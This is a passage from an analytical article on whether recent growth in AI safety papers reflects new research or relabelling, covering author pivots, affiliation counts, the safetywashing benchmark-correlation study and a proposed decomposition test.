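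Senior scientists also seem to have moved further from their earlier subjects. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) measures each author's distance from past work as a "pivot size". The average rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025 among senior authors and stayed fairly stable among junior ones. The change was most prominent in the physical sciences, a category that includes computer science. Neither study separates out safety researchers, but both make it plausible that established groups supplied many of the new safety papers.

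Some researchers kept their subject and changed conferences. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established authors in language processing. The share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026. A language researcher who sends a safety paper to ICLR instead of ACL adds one to the tracker's count without doing extra research.

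But this probably explains little of the growth. Silva and Oduro included three language processing conferences, so a move from one of those to ICLR would leave their total unchanged. They still found that safety made up 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025, close to the tracker's 6.1%.

### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The tracker's makers also searched authors' affiliations and papers' acknowledgements for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the makers could retrieve had one. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

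Nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting percentage. Over all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link. Excluding 2026, about 450 of 1,350 did, or a third, compared with 16% in 2026. The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. The drop is therefore probably real, provided the makers' list covers older organisations as well as it covers newer ones.

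The list includes large AI companies as well as specialist groups. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, led the most papers, with 48. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund, the next most acknowledged charitable funder, appears in 10.

The makers conclude that most of the growth comes from researchers outside these organisations. The numbers support this, but they don't show what those researchers did before. One might be a doctoral student who chose in 2023 to study deceptive chatbots, and another a security professor who has attacked machine learning systems for a decade and recently began to call the work safety. Neither needs a link to a safety organisation, so newcomers and relabelling would produce the same pattern. Researchers who do have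 a link might also have relabelled their work, for example to win a grant from a safety funder.

Author counts are just as ambiguous. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors in their collection of safety and ethics papers, and 78% of them had only one paper in it. Many could be newcomers whose second paper hasn't appeared yet. Others could be specialists in another subject who helped with one experiment, or robustness researchers whose other papers didn't pass the filters.

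### The safetywashing argument

Some work labelled as safety research may mainly make models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. It tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't.

The researchers gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures the most variation between models. For the 26 chatbots in the main analysis, it captured about 71% of the variation. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100%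 means it is reversed.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering expert science questions, for research on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
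| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the top four safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as another capability benchmark would. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

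The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its calibration is no better.

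Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons capability work gets counted as safety work: people assume that anything from a famous safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to funders. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure how often any of them applies.

The safetywashing study examined benchmarks and did not count papers, so its finding about half of the benchmarks does not apply to half of the safety literature. It also left out interpretability, the largest subject in both conference counts. Jailbreak tests, which much red-teaming research uses, had low or negative correlations with general capabilities. The study's criticism applies most directly to alignment training and scalable oversight, which together make up 27% of the tracker's safety papers and 23% of Silva and Oduro's.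 Both counts put research on truthfulness in a separate class. Silva and Oduro cite the study as a reason for excluding general gains in reliability from their safety total.

### Replies and later work

One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by some of the study's authors, questioned the use of correlations. A benchmark can rank models in the same order as capability even if their scores barely differ. Training a larger model would then do little to raise the score, so the benchmark would be of little use for safetywashing. The reader proposed measuring how much the score rises with capability. An author replied that the team had used correlations mainly to apply one standard measure to every benchmark.

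Judging a paper also differs from comparing models, because researchers often test a new technique by applying it to one model and comparing the results with and without it. An improvement in that experiment can't come from choosing a more capable model, even if the benchmark tracks capability across models. Ren and colleagues accept that this control can work but say that researchers often abandon it once a benchmark becomes popular.

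A more basic objection is that a property can depend on capability and still matter for safety. A medical chatbot that makes fewer factual errors is less likely to hurt someone, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They argue that such properties will probably improve anyway as models get better, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away by themselves. This is an argument about priorities, so a paper on factual errors could be a poor use of a safety funder's money and still be correctly labeled as safety research.

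Capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might do worse than the much older GPT-2 on a safety test because GPT-2 isn't capable of helping someone design a weapon. A strong negative correlation between capability and safety scores may therefore mean only that weak models are harmless.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran newer tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The benchmark's usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The usual score is also flawed because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69, higher than five of the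 21 models with valid results.

The choice of models mattered too. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of harmless records passed was 0.85 for the first nine models but only 0.16 for 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests (a correlation of −0.64 with seven models) also disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues used more models, but theirs date from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages may not hold for current chatbots. Their advice to report a new benchmark's correlation with capability still makes sense, as long as researchers recalculate the correlation for new models.

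### Papers that became more committed

Silva and Oduro found that papers became more committed to safety as the field grew. This suggests that the growth did not come mostly from authors adding a line about safety to ordinary papers, which should have led more papers over time to treat safety as a side note.

This is good evidence against the most superficial kind of relabelling. It is weaker evidence against more thorough relabelling, because the study's model read only titles and abstracts. A paper that presents an old method as a defence against misuse throughout would be classed as fully committed. The finding also depends on the study's least reliable label.

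The finding is compatible with the safetywashing argument, because a team can sincerely want to make models safer and still measure its progress with a benchmark that mainly tracks capability. The team's aim may be clear from the abstract, but readers need to check the methods to tell whether the experiment measures safety separately from capability.

A change in wording can't account for every paper. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts described no harm, and only 2% of interpretability abstracts mentioned harm to people. Interpretability papers entered the count because of what they studied, often without mentioning danger. Some authors may have replaced "explainability" with "interpretability", but the two usually involve different methods.

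In other cases, there is more reason to suspect relabelling. Under Silva and Oduro's rule on image classifiers and language models, researchers who switch from studying one to the other can appear to have changed fields. A research group may also change its name and continue the same work. Work can also lose the safety label, as may have happened with training on human feedback.

### A test that could separate the explanations

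Nobody appears to have compared what safety researchers published before and after 2022, or systematically checked the aims stated in safety papers' abstracts against the methods used. One way to make the first comparison would be to take the 744 safety papers that the tracker found for 2025 and look up what each paper's senior author published before 2022. Using only first authors would work less well, since many are students with no earlier papers.

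Readers would then compare the old and new papers, with the titles, abstracts and introductions removed, and record the methods, the data and what each experiment measured. The references would provide another check, because someone who has changed only the label should still cite much the same research. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) describes a measure of how far researchers move, based on the overlap between the works cited in their new and past papers.

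| Explanation | Methods and measurements | Cited work |
|---|---|---|
| New label | Much the same | Much the same |
| Move to language models | Familiar methods on new systems | Partly new |
| New safety work by an established group | New questions and measurements | Mostly new |
| Newcomer to research | No earlier papers to compare | No earlier papers to compare |

The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition could turn these comparisons into percentages. Economists developed it to study pay gaps, and it splits a change into a part due to the mix of cases and a part due to how people treat similar cases. Jurgens applied it to the growing share of language researchers' papers that appear at general machine learning conferences. With broad subject categories, 58% of the increase came from authors sending papers on the same subjects to different conferences, and most of the rest came from changes of subject.

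For safety, the calculation would separate changes of subject from changes of description. Suppose that 20% of a group's papers before 2022 were about attacks on models, and that 10% of those presented themselves as safety research. By 2025, 30% are about attacks, and half of those present themselves as safety research. None of the group's other papers do. (These figures are invented.) The safety share has risen from 2% to 15%, or 13 points:

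- More attack papers, described as before: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 point
- The original share of attack papers, described as safety more often: 0.20 × 0.40 = 8 points
- Both changes together: 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 points

The 8 points would be the first place to look for relabelling. Some of that could still be real change if the newer attacks test dangerous behaviour that the older ones didn't, so readers would have to check those papers' methods.

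The result would also depend on how finely the study divided subjects. Jurgens used one set of categories that put about 74% of papers under "Artificial Intelligence", and under it, authors who had moved away from language processing conferences seemed to have changed subject no more than those who stayed. With 50 narrower groups, the authors who moved had clearly changed more. A study of safety papers would need categories narrow enough to distinguish attacks on image models from attacks on chatbots.

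A similar study could use grant proposals. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) compared proposals to NSF and NIH from 2023 to 2025 with the same investigators' proposals from the previous two years. Proposals with more signs of AI-written text differed no more from the investigator's earlier work. This suggests that AI writing tools wouldn't badly distort such comparisons. But comparing whole proposals would count new vocabulary as a change in the research, so a test for relabelling should compare only the sections that describe the planned experiments.
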